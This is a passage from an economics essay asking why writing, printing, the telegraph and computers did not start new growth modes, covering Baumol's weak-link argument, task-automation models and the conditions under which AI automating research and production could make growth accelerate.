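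Kremer also considers a version with a lower φ. With the modern estimate of −2 and the same share for land, a larger stock of ideas supports more inventors but makes new ideas harder for each of them to find, and the two effects cancel out. Population then grows at a constant rate of 3 × δ whatever its size, so the third column of the table measures δ. That column is flat after 3000 BCE, so writing still has no visible effect at first. But its values triple between 1400 and 1800, which would fit a large effect from printing.

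I would not put much weight on this second reading for printing. Most people in the world lived nowhere near a European press, population was recovering from the Black Death in 1400, and φ may have been quite different before modern science. Still, the same figures fit either no effect from printing or a large one, depending on the value of φ, which nobody can measure for that period.

In Kremer's model, whether populations are in contact matters more than how fast they communicate. If two equally large populations that had never met begin to exchange ideas, each gains access to twice as many inventors, even if the ideas take a very long time to arrive. Kremer finds that among societies with no such contact, those with more land, and so more people at the start, had faster technological progress. Ships that reached the Americas could therefore change the growth rate, unlike a telegraph cable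 between New York and Liverpool.

The loop from technology to population eventually ended. As incomes rose, people began to have fewer children, and better technology no longer brought a matching increase in the number of inventors. Without the loop, and with φ below 1, a rise in δ has only the level effect in Jones's model. Writing and printing appeared while the loop still operated, so they could have had a permanent effect on growth. The computer appeared after the loop had ended in the rich countries, where most researchers were.

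### A run of inventions

The remaining way to raise growth permanently is for δ to keep rising. If it grows at a steady rate every year, the formula becomes

long-run growth rate of A = (λn + growth rate of δ) ÷ (1 − φ).

Most information technologies didn't improve for long enough to raise the growth rate of output. English book prices leveled off within a century of Gutenberg, and the Atlantic cable removed most of the delay in transatlantic news in a single step.

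Computing is the exception. After 1980, the cost of a calculation halved roughly every 13 months. If each halving had made researchers 2% more productive, δ would have grown by about 1.8% a year and long-run growth would have been 0.6 percentage points higher. American productivity growth shows no lasting rise of that size. Either cheap calculation helped researchers less than that, perhaps because they spend most of their time on other things, or it offset something that was slowing growth.

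The second possibility is plausible because level effects have sustained American growth for decades. Jones (2022) divides the 2% annual growth in income per person since 1950 into its sources. Better education contributed 0.5 percentage points, a larger share of people in work 0.2, better use of people's talents and other resources 0.3, and a rising share of people in research 0.7. Population growth contributed the remaining 0.3 points and is the only source that can continue indefinitely in the model. More than 80% of the growth therefore came from changes that must eventually end.

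Information technology may account for part of the 0.7 points attributed to research. Jones calculates the contribution of research as what is left after subtracting everything else, and assumes that δ did not change. If computers made researchers more productive, that gain is counted as part of research's contribution.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened, even with machines improving as fast as they did. The figure is rough because they used ChatGPT to judge which tasks machines had taken over and when. It also covers far more than computers. But it suggests that steady growth depended on businesses continually finding new uses for machines.

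In the worked example, a single doubling of δ raises the growth rate of A temporarily, after which it gradually returns to 1.33%. To keep A growing at 2%, δ would have to rise by 2% a year, doubling every 35 years. One new research technology per generation would be enough if each doubled δ, and each would seem to leave the growth rate unchanged. After 150 years, A would be about 2.7 times as high as it would have been without these technologies.

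## How slow tasks limit the gain from fast information processing

Besides improving research, information technology can raise output directly in offices, shops and factories, where the gain depends on how much of the work is information processing. A computer can invert a large matrix almost instantly, but, as Jones points out, a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. If the decision takes an hour and the calculation takes a second, a computer a million times faster shortens the whole task by only about a second.

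### Baumol's slow sector

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided the economy into a sector where output per worker grows steadily and one where it hardly grows. He thought the difference came from the role of labour. Someone who buys an air conditioner does not care how many hours of work went into it, so the maker can keep reducing them. In teaching or live music, people are paying for the labour itself. A half-hour piece for five players takes two and a half hours of labour, and neither the musicians nor the audience would want to shorten the piece.

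Workers can move between the two sectors, so wages in both rise together. If wages and productivity in the fast sector rise by 2% a year, its cost per unit stays the same. The slow sector must pay the higher wages without producing more per worker, so its cost per unit rises by 2% a year indefinitely.

The effect on growth depends on the buyers. Some slow products lose most of their customers as they become more expensive, and Baumol mentions stately homes and handmade furniture. But families kept paying for higher education, and an economy that wants more of everything, education included, has to move workers into the slow sector. If people want the two kinds of output in fixed proportions and the workforce is constant,

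growth rate of output = growth rate of productivity in the fast sector × share of workers still in the fast sector.

For example, suppose the fast sector's productivity grows by 3% a year and each sector starts with half the workers. Output at first grows by 1.5% a year. After 50 years, 82% of workers are in the slow sector and growth is down to about 0.5%. After a century, the figures are 95% and 0.1%. Output can never more than double, because the slow sector can at most double its workforce. If productivity in the fast sector grew by 30% a year instead of 3%, output would approach the same limit in about a tenth of the time, and growth would still fall towards zero.

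This model is simplified, and productivity in real services does improve a little. If the slow sector's productivity grew by 1% a year, total growth would gradually fall towards 1% rather than zero.

Nordhaus (2006), in *Baumol's Diseases*, tested the argument on American industries between 1948 and 2001. In industries where productivity grew slowly, prices rose and output fell relative to other industries, but output fell too little to offset the higher prices. These industries' share of the economy therefore grew, which lowered overall productivity growth.

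The measurements are uncertain, because nobody has a good way to count what a teacher or a doctor produces. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* discusses this problem and also notes that businesses, not households, buy many services. A cleaning firm whose productivity rises by 0.5% a year lowers the costs of the car factory it cleans, which adds to the factory's own productivity gains. A shift towards services that businesses buy can therefore raise total growth.

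### What happens to a sector's share

Baumol's result follows from weighting each sector's productivity growth by its share of income, as Clark did for printing and Oliner and Sichel did for computers. If a sector with 2% of income becomes 10% more productive, total output rises by about 0.2%.

The rule is accurate for small changes, but large ones alter the shares. Suppose a sector with 2% of income becomes 100 million times as productive, roughly the improvement in computers since the early 1970s. If its share stayed at 2%, output would rise by 45%. With fixed proportions, as in Baumol's example, the share shrinks almost to nothing and output rises by only 2%.

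Which case applies depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), or how easily one task or input can replace another. If σ is 1, a task that gets cheaper keeps its share of income, because people use proportionately more of it. Its share rises if σ is above 1 and falls if σ is below 1. When σ is below 1, no amount of one task can make up for the complete absence of another. Fixed proportions mean that σ is 0. Nordhaus's findings point to a value between 0 and 1, since buyers bought less of the slow services but spent a growing share of income on them.

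Economists use the terms "bottleneck" and "weak link" for an essential task that improves slowly. Conversable Economist gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger. It exploded in 1986 because rubber seals became brittle in cold weather, and better engines or computers would not have saved it.

### If a task became free

Jones and Tonetti calculate the most an economy could gain if some tasks became free and unlimited while everything else stayed the same. The reasoning is easiest to follow when σ is 0.5, because 1 ÷ output is then a sum with one term for each task, and each term shrinks as more of its task gets done. In a competitive economy, a task's share of income equals its term's share of the sum. If a task with share s becomes unlimited, its term disappears and 1 − s of the sum remains, so output rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − s).

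For any σ below 1, the formula is

new output ÷ old output = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)).

The table gives the resulting rise in output.

| Share of income before the task becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| 10% | 3% | 5% | 11% | 37% |
| 50% | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

Software accounts for about 2% of American output. If σ is 0.5, unlimited free software would therefore make the country about 2% richer, roughly one year of normal growth. Spread over 20 years, that gain would add 0.1 percentage points to annual growth, and nothing afterward. Large gains require both a large share of output and a fairly high σ.

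These figures leave out the gain from moving the people and machines that used to do the free task into other work. Programmers whose work became free, for example, would find other jobs. If they and their equipment were as useful in the remaining tasks as those already used there, the exponent in the formula would be −1/(1−σ) instead of −σ/(1−σ). With σ at 0.5, the gain from free software would be 4% instead of 2%. If half of income went to the tasks that became free, output would quadruple instead of doubling. In Baumol's example, where σ is 0, the whole gain comes from workers who move to other tasks.

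The difference is therefore modest for software or books but very large for anything that covers much of the economy. In either version, making a task free raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, because the task can become free only once.

### Why American growth continued

Jones and Tonetti argue that American growth lasted for 150 years because machines kept taking over new tasks, even though each improved task soon stopped adding much to growth. In their model, people or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. A firm switches to machines when the costs are equal, so it gains nothing at first. It gains later because machines improve faster than people do. If a machine's productivity at a task grows 3.6% a year faster than a clerk's, it doubles relative to the clerk's in about 20 years.

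Total factor productivity growth in the model is

improvement in people and everything else + capital's share of income × (improvement in machines − improvement in people).

For American private business from 1950 to 2023, Jones and Tonetti's estimates are

−0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6% ≈ 1.2% a year.

The official data already remove the effect of better education, so the first number does not mean that workers learned nothing. Jones and Tonetti suggest comparing a graduate today, without a computer, with a graduate in 1950. Today's graduate is probably not much better at inverting matrices or writing essays.

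Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate how quickly automation had spread, so that they could separate the contributions of people and machines. They estimated that machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and about four-fifths in 2023. Each year, on average, machines took on 1.7% of the tasks that people still did, which let workers concentrate on fewer tasks. If σ is 0.3, this would make labour about 2.4% more productive each year. The corresponding measure of labour productivity grew by 2.3% a year, which leaves no growth to attribute to improvement in the workers themselves.

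The model also explains the estimate that productivity growth would have been 87% lower if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950. Machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did, but those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, instead of reaching 42%. Further improvements in the machines would then have added almost nothing to output.

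The losses differ by industry. Farming would have lost 28% of its productivity growth if automation had stopped in 1950. If it had stopped in 1987, car makers would have lost 57%, shops and software firms 50%, and computer makers 20%. These are minimum estimates, because Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks machines took over used at least as much labour as the average human task. They justify this by observing that machines tend to be good at work that people find hard, such as long calculations.

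The results depend heavily on assumptions. Freezing automation in 1950 would have removed at least 57% of growth if σ is 0.1, and 134% if σ is 0.5, in which case productivity would have fallen. The speed of automation matters even more. If the true rate was half the rate obtained from ChatGPT, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve drops from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. People and other causes could then account for nearly all of the growth.

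The estimates have also changed between drafts. In February 2026 Jones and Tonetti put the gap in improvement at at least 5 points a year, and Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) summarised their answer as automation explaining around half of past growth. The March draft lowered the gap to at least 3 points across all industries and gave the 87% figure. They seem to have lowered σ since then. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), written in July, refers to a value of 0.2, which also fits Jones's more recent calculation that output would rise by 19% if half of all inputs became free.

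The general argument does not depend on such precise numbers. Aghion, Jones and Jones had earlier modeled how growth could stay steady under continual automation. Better machines lower capital's share of income by making the tasks they already do cheaper, while automation raises it by giving machines more tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's data, these effects roughly balanced for half a century, with capital's share at 35% in 1950 and 33% in 2000. On this account, the computer was one of many machines that kept growth steady as older ones ran out of new uses.

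### The income share of computers

The best recent evidence on weak links is information technology's share of income in private business, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Over the same quarter-century, computing became far cheaper and more common. Jones and Tonetti argue that we should expect this pattern if σ is below 1.

A falling share also explains why rapid progress in computing can add less and less to growth. Computers that improve by 30% a year add about 1.3 percentage points to annual growth when their share of income is 4.3%, but only 0.9 points when it is 3.0%.

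But the fall is surprisingly small for an economy with a low σ. With σ at 0.5, a thousandfold increase in computing relative to output should cut computing's share of income to a thousandth of its earlier level. If business computing did increase that much after 2000, a fall from 4.3% to 3.0% would by itself imply a σ of about 0.95. A weak-link economy could still produce such a small fall if firms kept finding new tasks for computers. Running the payroll on a faster machine adds almost no value, but computers earn additional income when a warehouse starts using them for its deliveries.

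The late 1990s also suggest that new uses of computers mattered. With computers' share of income at 3.7% and σ at 0.5, free computing would have raised output by about 4%, or 8% if the people and equipment it replaced had moved to other work. If the boom lifted output per hour to about 9% above its old trend, it added more than free computing could have in tasks computers already did. This comparison is rough because part of the boom had other causes. But computers' share of income rose during those years, which is hard to explain unless they were taking on new work.

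### Printing and the telegraph

The same formula gives much smaller gains for printing and the telegraph. English books were worth about 0.11% of national income in the 1550s. An unlimited supply of free books would have raised output by 0.11% with σ at 0.5, and by only 0.33% even with σ at 0.75. In the United States, telegrams cost senders about 0.15% of output in 1890, so free telegrams would have raised output by 0.15% with σ at 0.5.

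By the same formula, for free copying to raise output by a tenth, copying would need to account for 9% of all income if σ is 0.5, or 20% if σ is 0.3. No medieval country can have spent anything like that on scribes. Most people worked in farming, and cheaper copying did not reduce the labour needed to grow food.

These figures are more useful as estimates of what English readers or American businesses stood to gain from even cheaper books and telegrams than of what printing and the telegraph had already done. The telegraph's measured benefits to single-track railways and the cotton trade came to about 1% of output, roughly seven times the gain the formula gives for making telegrams free.

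### Benefits that income shares miss

The gap is partly due to spillovers, which the formula misses because a task's share of income depends only on what people pay for it. Spillovers are probably largest in research, because a discovery can make many other tasks easier, while the formula assumes that everything else stays the same. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and co-authors in which discoveries in one field aid progress in others. In that model, growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

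Spillovers can make the gain from an information technology many times larger than its share implies, but they do not by themselves raise growth permanently. The telegraph's effect on growth ended once the network was complete, however large its unmeasured benefits were. Spillovers to research raise growth for longer, but this effect also fades if ideas get harder to find.

Income shares also mislead when a technology creates something new. In 1865 nobody could send a telegram across the Atlantic, so such telegrams had no share of income, and the formula would have predicted no gain from the cable that opened the next year. A better starting point would have been the income that cotton merchants and mills were losing because their news was ten days old, which the accounts did not record as spending on communication.

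English printing also fits the formula poorly. Between the first decade of the sixteenth century and the 1550s, the value of English-printed books rose from 0.02% to 0.11% of national income, even as books got cheaper. If σ had been below 1 and nothing else had changed, the share should have fallen. The Reformation, a growing number of readers and the replacement of imported books may explain some of the increase. But for many new products, lower prices early on probably bring in so many new customers that total spending rises. The weak-link formula describes a later stage, when most people who want the product already have it.

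Jones and Tonetti treat new products as new ways to do old tasks. A tractor is a new way to till soil, and by the same logic a telegram is a new way to send news. This keeps the list of tasks fixed, which makes the model much simpler. But some tasks, such as repairing a computer, did not always exist, and Jones and Tonetti note that adding new tasks can reduce output in the model if every task is essential. That is an odd result for an economy in which people choose what to produce, and it suggests that a fixed list poorly represents inventions that change which tasks people do.

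Businesses can also redesign work so that a slow task matters less. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, which firms combine into tasks and jobs. Suppose an insurance claim goes through five steps and a machine can do the second and fourth. A clerk has to pass the claim to the machine twice and check the result each time. If the machine becomes able to do the third step too, it can do all three in a row, and the clerk checks only the final result. This small improvement saves the clerk the third step and the handovers before and after it. Gains can therefore come in sudden jumps, and the share of the work that a single step used to take up is a poor guide to their size.

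Retailing is an example of how redesign can raise productivity in a sector that looks permanently slow. Baumol thought that self-service and supermarkets had made shops more productive, but that a service such as retailing could not keep improving indefinitely. In Jones and Tonetti's data, however, total factor productivity in American retailing grew by 1.7% a year between 1987 and 2017, the same rate as in car making. Shops had found ways to sell more goods with less labour per sale.

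It is harder to know how much redesign raises σ itself. Jones and Tonetti rely partly on estimates of how easily firms can replace labour with capital. One review puts the average at 0.3, and other recent studies find values from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these numbers as upper limits on σ, because the estimates include cases in which firms respond to higher wages by automating more tasks. This is reasonable for a given list of tasks over a few years. Over several decades, people can also change what they want. Baumol himself noted that mass media had produced close substitutes for live performance. Five musicians still need half an hour to play a half-hour piece, but a million people can hear the recording.

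If σ were 0.9, free software would raise output by about 20% instead of 2%, and at 0.95 by nearly 50%. The formula is so sensitive to σ in this range that the evidence cannot give a reliable upper limit on the long-run gain. However, the recording helped because it replaced most of what concertgoers paid for. Cheap information offered no comparable substitute for growing food in the sixteenth century or laying railway track in the nineteenth.

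## Whether the cases count against a knowledge-based account of growth

All four information technologies made something much cheaper or faster, but none accounted for more than a few percent of the economy.

| | Fall in cost or delay | Share of the economy | Measured gain | Time before growth sped up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Unknown | About 1% of Egyptians could read | None visible, though even a doubling of growth might not show | About 2,400 years, if writing explains the possible rise after 1000 BCE |
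| Printing | Setting out a text: over 300-fold per copy. Books: two-thirds in 50 years | Books: 0.02–0.11% of English income | Less than 0.03 percentage points a year in the sixteenth century | 150 to 350 years |
| Telegraph | News across the Atlantic: from ten days old to about one | Telegrams: 0.15% of American output in 1890 | About 1% of output | Growth was already speeding up |
| Computer | One calculation: seven-trillion-fold by 2006, compared with working by hand | Information technology: 3–4.3% of private business income since the 1990s | Up to about 9% of output per hour, 1995–2004 | Four to five decades, then a burst that faded |

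These cases suggest an argument against the knowledge-based account:

1. If better ways of handling knowledge cause new growth modes, then writing, printing, the telegraph and the computer should have caused them.
2. They did not.
3. So the account is false, or at least incomplete.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to keep the account as it stands has to reject one of them.

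### Whether computers did start a new mode

Two recent papers imply that the second premise is wrong about computers. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) calculates that world output per person grew by 1.20% a year before the digital revolution, which it dates from 1970, and by 2.50% a year afterward. But American productivity growth fell soon after 1970, and much of the world's later growth came from poorer countries such as China catching up. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected American growth of at least 3.5% a year from about 2002, but FAI's *Kurzweilomics revisited* finds no obvious increase between then and 2024.

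*Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) starts its "information era" in the 1960s or 1970s, when growth slowed and world population left the accelerating curve it had followed for two thousand years. The growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since halved, mainly because people have fewer children, and it is hard to see how the computers of the time could have caused that. The model treats the previous two thousand years as a single era, so neither printing nor the telegraph starts a new mode in it.

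### The effect came late

Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* treats printing and science as the forerunners of industry, and writing as the forerunner of farming. If this is right, a growth mode should follow each great information technology. Printing at least came before industry, but people were farming more than four thousand years before anyone in Uruk wrote. Foresight gets around this by including cave pictures and tally marks, but true writing still has no growth mode of its own.

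This reply also needs a limit on the lag, because if printing took up to 350 years, a defender can say that the computer's effect is still on its way. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, suggests a better measure than years in a comment on Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He expects the wait for faster growth to be a small multiple of the economy's current doubling time. World population was doubling every 210 to 280 years in the centuries after Gutenberg, so printing's lag was between half a doubling and 1.7 doublings. The world economy, with doubling times of 15 to 23 years, has doubled between three and a half and five times since the first electronic computers. Measured in doublings, computers have already had at least twice as long as printing took.

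### Information needs other things to work

Cheap information may be necessary for faster growth but achieve little without literacy, markets, energy or good institutions. If so, places with the same technology should fare very differently, as they did with printing. Korea had metal type and an alphabet but lacked a competitive book market. To illustrate how much institutions can matter, Garfinkel gives the modern example of South Korea, whose economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history, despite their many similarities.

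Garfinkel also stresses the limited supply of energy before fossil fuels. A water wheel, for example, could drive only the machines beside it. Printing more books could not remove that limit. But Garfinkel accepts that coal mattered little before the nineteenth century, so coal cannot explain why English productivity began to grow around 1600.

The computer is the hardest case for this reply. The United States in 1970 had widespread literacy, large markets, plenty of energy and well-funded research, yet its growth rate did not jump. A defender therefore needs to say what else was missing.

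### Text is not the same as skill

Reading a book about casting type is not enough to make someone a printer. If people mostly learn useful skills from each other, technologies that move text should raise growth less than those that bring people together. The early spread of printing fits this well, because printers learned the craft from each other for decades before the first known printed guide to casting type. Hanson makes the related point in IEEE Spectrum that most small improvements come from the people who build and use things, not from research laboratories.

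But people do learn useful things from documents, as inventors near patent libraries did. The telephone let people explain things in conversation, and American growth stayed on its trend. Software is an even bigger problem for this reply, because a program can carry out its own instructions. Once a programmer has written payroll rules into a program, a firm can apply them without training a clerk. If books had little effect on growth because only skilled readers could use what they contained, computers removed that limit for many tasks, and the growth rate still did not change.

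### Growth would have slowed without them

In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Anton Howes, a historian of the Industrial Revolution, describes growth as a series of level effects. Growth looks steady when these effects arrive close together, and the economy stagnates when they are further apart.

On this view, each information technology replaced gains that were running out. Computers fit this best, since they accounted for about half of American labour productivity growth in the early 1990s. Writing fits worst, because world population was growing by well under 0.1% a year when scribes first used it, leaving hardly any growth to sustain.

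Even if this reply is right about computers, it accepts the second premise. It makes knowledge part of the explanation for steady growth at 2% a year, but doesn't explain how growth reached that rate.

### Too little of the economy changed

Howes also points out that even a brilliant improvement in manufacturing would barely have affected total output in 1300, when most people farmed. If only changes that reach most of the economy can start a new growth mode, that would explain why none of the four technologies did.

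Whether the computer is a counterexample depends on what counts as reaching most of the economy. It is one if we count users, since most American businesses were investing in computers by the late 1990s, but not if we measure share of income. Income share is the better measure here, because a firm that uses a computer for its payroll may do most of its other work as before.

Income shares also depend on what people want to buy. Howes cites a comparison by Clark in which English living standards passed their medieval level only in the nineteenth century if wages are valued by what a farm labourer bought, but improved steadily from about 1500 if they are valued by what a middle-class American buys today. Presumably modern buyers spend more of their money on goods that were getting cheaper, such as books. Cheap printing was worth little to the whole economy partly because most people had to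 spend their income on food.

A small starting share does not rule out a new mode, though. Whether one begins depends on the share that the fast-growing part eventually reaches, which is much harder to judge in advance.

### Replies that fit any outcome

Together, these replies could explain away almost any evidence. If growth rises soon after an invention, a defender of the knowledge-based account can credit the invention, and if it rises three centuries later, the defender can say the effect was slow. If growth never rises, the defender can say that some other condition was missing or that growth would otherwise have fallen.

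To make the account testable, a defender has to specify the lag and the other conditions before looking at the result. For example, a defender might claim that a thousandfold fall in the cost of handling information, in a literate market economy with plenty of energy, will at least double the growth rate within three doublings of output. The computer met those conditions in the United States and growth did not double, so that claim is false. The defender could then add another condition, but would need a different case to test it on.

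### Whether there were separate modes at all

The first premise assumes that growth comes in separate modes, which Roodman doubts. Leaving out random shocks and a small rate of decay, his model is

growth rate of world output = s × (world output)^B.

Here s is a constant. If B is 0, output grows at a steady rate. If B is above 0, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, and no special invention is needed to start each acceleration. Roodman puts B at 0.55 (standard error 0.05) using estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. When he varied the historical figures according to their estimated uncertainty, B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62.

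On Roodman's graph for Open Philanthropy, the farming and industrial revolutions look like small fluctuations in one long rise. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also finds that the growth rate rose roughly in line with the size of the economy. If this is right, there were no separate growth modes that writing or printing could have started. On this view, a larger population found more ideas, as in Kremer's model, and better ways to share ideas were part of the same gradual process.

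The model underpredicts nineteenth-century growth, however. Roodman fitted it to data up to 1700 and simulated what might happen next. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. In the same test for 1870 and 1913, each time using only earlier data, actual output was again above the 90th percentile. Roodman takes this as strong evidence that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model implies.

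Garfinkel doubts that the older data show any acceleration. Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel fitted a similar equation to population up to 1700 and found that B could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5, a range that includes steady growth. Growth seemed to accelerate when he gave longer intervals more weight, but mostly because of the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when people were taking up farming.

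He also points out that a single jump can look like continuous acceleration. If there had been no growth before 1700 and steady growth of 2% a year afterwards, fitting the equation would still give a B above 0. A good fit to the whole record therefore doesn't show that growth was already speeding up before industrialization.

The poor quality of the data does not favour separate modes either. Hanson based his three modes on a series by the economist Brad DeLong, with changes to the prehistoric population figures. DeLong (2026) describes his long-run figures as "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses" in *The Practice & Scope of Economic History*.

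Roodman replied that Garfinkel had concentrated on whether B is 1, when any value above 0 means acceleration. He also objected that without a clear statistical model of the errors, people can claim that almost any curve fits. Garfinkel accepted both criticisms but still leaned towards a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution. China had roughly 30 times as many people as Britain, yet most of the key inventions came from Britain, which is awkward for a theory in which larger populations produce faster progress. Roodman was open to the idea that growth had sped up in episodes, but knew of no simple theory that would produce such episodes.

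Christiano raised a problem with explaining the jump by a list of conditions. If growth depends on energy, markets, literacy and institutions, and these improved at different times, growth should have sped up gradually. Garfinkel answered that the changes may have triggered one another. In Robert Allen's history of the Industrial Revolution, for example, trade raised English wages, and high wages combined with cheap coal made it profitable to invent machines that saved labour. Jobs in trade and manufacturing also encouraged people to learn to read. But Garfinkel admitted that such accounts are never entirely satisfying.

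Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with continuous acceleration. That seems fair, and it leaves the first premise in doubt. But the argument also works without separate modes. If an information technology greatly increased growth, output should have risen above the path that earlier growth implied. Roodman's tests go back only to 1600, too late to cover writing. He reports no such surprise for 1600 or 1700, when printing was well established. The surprises began in 1820, before the first commercial telegraphs.

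### Which versions survive

The cases refute the claim that every great fall in the cost of handling knowledge starts a new growth mode. The computer is the best evidence, because the cost of computing fell furthest and economists have good data on what followed. Writing adds little evidence, since even a doubling of the growth rate might not be detectable.

The four cases are compatible with both Mokyr's account and Jones's theory but do little to confirm them, because neither implied that any of the four technologies would start a new growth mode. Mokyr's account also requires experimental science, skilled artisans and regular contact between them, so a press or a telegraph alone would not be enough. In Jones's theory, if ideas get harder to find, cheaper communication raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

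In another version that fits the cases, new knowledge changes the growth rate only when it transforms most of the work that goes into output. Farming changed how most people got their food, and industry eventually changed how people made and moved most goods. This version is easier to test, because economists can estimate how much of the economy's work a technology has taken over. If a technology took over most of that work and the growth rate stayed the same, this version would be wrong too.

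## Whether AI differs because it does cognitive work

Writing, printing and the telegraph stored, copied or carried what people had already thought. A cheaper book took as long to read, and a merchant with a telegram still had to decide how much cotton to ship. People who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to be different argue that it can do the reading and deciding itself. If so, it would produce thought as well as distribute it, and it might transform most of the work that goes into output, as farming and industry did.

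### Thinking as a scarce input

In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson describes human time and attention as the one thing the economy is always short of. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes to wages, and much of the rest pays for labour indirectly. A machine that could replace workers would therefore affect a far larger share of the economy than the press or the telegraph did.

Such a machine would also be cheap to copy. Hanson guesses that the first might cost billions of dollars, the first copy only millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. A firm could train a few machines intensively and copy the best one, whereas every human apprentice has to be trained from the beginning.

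Hanson gives three reasons why growth would speed up. Firms could build machines much faster than families and schools can raise new workers, which might by itself double or quadruple the growth rate. Computing gets cheaper much faster than the economy grows, so once most workers are computers, the cost of adding a worker would fall just as fast. And a faster-growing economy would use more computers and spend more on developing them, which should make them improve faster.

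Growth sped up 60- to 250-fold in the transitions to farming and industry. Another jump of that size would cut the economy's doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. But this extrapolates from only two cases, and the three reasons don't imply such an extreme change. Hanson expected the machines to be computer copies of human brains rather than today's trained models, but the argument applies to any machines that can do most important mental tasks about as well as people.

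### When output can buy research

AI could restore the loop Kremer described, in which higher output led to more inventors. That loop ended in the rich countries as families had fewer children. If computers can do research, an economy with twice the output can buy twice the research effort.

It can also buy twice as many machines to produce goods. Suppose output is A × K^β, where K is the stock of machines, including AI workers, and β measures how strongly output responds to having more of them. Doubling the machines multiplies output by 2^β. Doubling research effort eventually multiplies the stock of ideas by 2^(λ/(1−φ)). If the two effects together more than double output, each doubling pays for more than another doubling, and growth accelerates without limit. The condition is

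β + λ ÷ (1 − φ) > 1.

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use this condition and estimate the second term at 0.32 for the American economy, based on Bloom and colleagues' evidence that ideas get harder to find, so β has to exceed 0.68. While people do most of the work, capital's share of income is a reasonable guide to β, and it is only about 0.4. If AI could do all the work, β should be close to 1, because a second factory with its own machines and AI workers should produce as much as the first.

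| Who does the work | β | Feedback through research | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do the research and much of the production, as now | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| AI does the research only | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| AI does the production only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AI does both | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

On these figures, automating research alone would not make growth explode. In a review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek similarly find that automating research alone might not raise the growth rate dramatically, although fully automating production would do so under a wide range of assumptions.

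Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, work through a case where machines do all the research and people make all the goods. New ideas per year are then K × A^φ, and β is 0. Growth explodes if φ is above 0, meaning that earlier discoveries make later ones easier, but not if φ is −2, the estimate for the whole economy. AI might be much better than people at finding ideas, but Aghion and colleagues point out that this does not change which ideas there are to find.

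They also consider research that still needs people for some tasks. If those tasks are essential and φ is below 1, a one-time advance in automation raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. If machines keep taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth is permanently higher but does not explode. Growth can explode while people still do part of the work only if tasks can replace each other more easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 or above.

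Copying AI workers could raise growth a great deal even without new ideas. In a separate calculation, Erdil and Besiroglu hold technology constant and let the economy invest 20% of its output in machines and AI workers. Growth then exceeds 30% a year once the equivalent of one human worker costs less than about $15,000. They estimate that enough computing power to match a brain already cost about that much in 2023. But if a brain does ten times as much computation as they assumed, which is within the range of expert estimates, growth of 30% looks unlikely at 2023 prices. Hardware was getting cheaper at a rate that would make up that difference in about eight years. The calculation also leaves out robot bodies, and an industrial welding robot cost around $100,000.

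Growth of 30% a year could not last long on Earth. Built-up land could expand less than seventyfold before it covered all habitable land. If land use had to rise in step with output, the economy would reach that limit in about 16 years. Even explosive growth could therefore turn out to be a very large level effect rather than a permanent rise in the growth rate. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

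### AI that improves AI

The feedback could be stronger within AI research, because its discoveries improve the researchers. If a better algorithm makes every AI researcher proportionally more productive, research effort rises with the stock of ideas, and the exponent on A in the idea production function becomes λ + φ. If that sum exceeds 1, progress accelerates even when the number of computers stays fixed.

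Many technologies help improve themselves. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which run the software that engineers use to design better chips. With φ at about 0.8 for chips, this loop would have been explosive if computers had done all the research. But chip makers needed more and more researchers, so chips were evidently speeding up only part of the work.

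*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates how close AI is to a self-sustaining acceleration. The threshold is that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score based on many tests of AI, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Reported speedups in engineers' work suggest a gain of about 9% per point since companies introduced AI coding agents. That gain has been rising, so the estimate does not rule out an acceleration soon. The estimate is uncertain, partly because AI companies publish little about how they divide their research spending between staff and computing.

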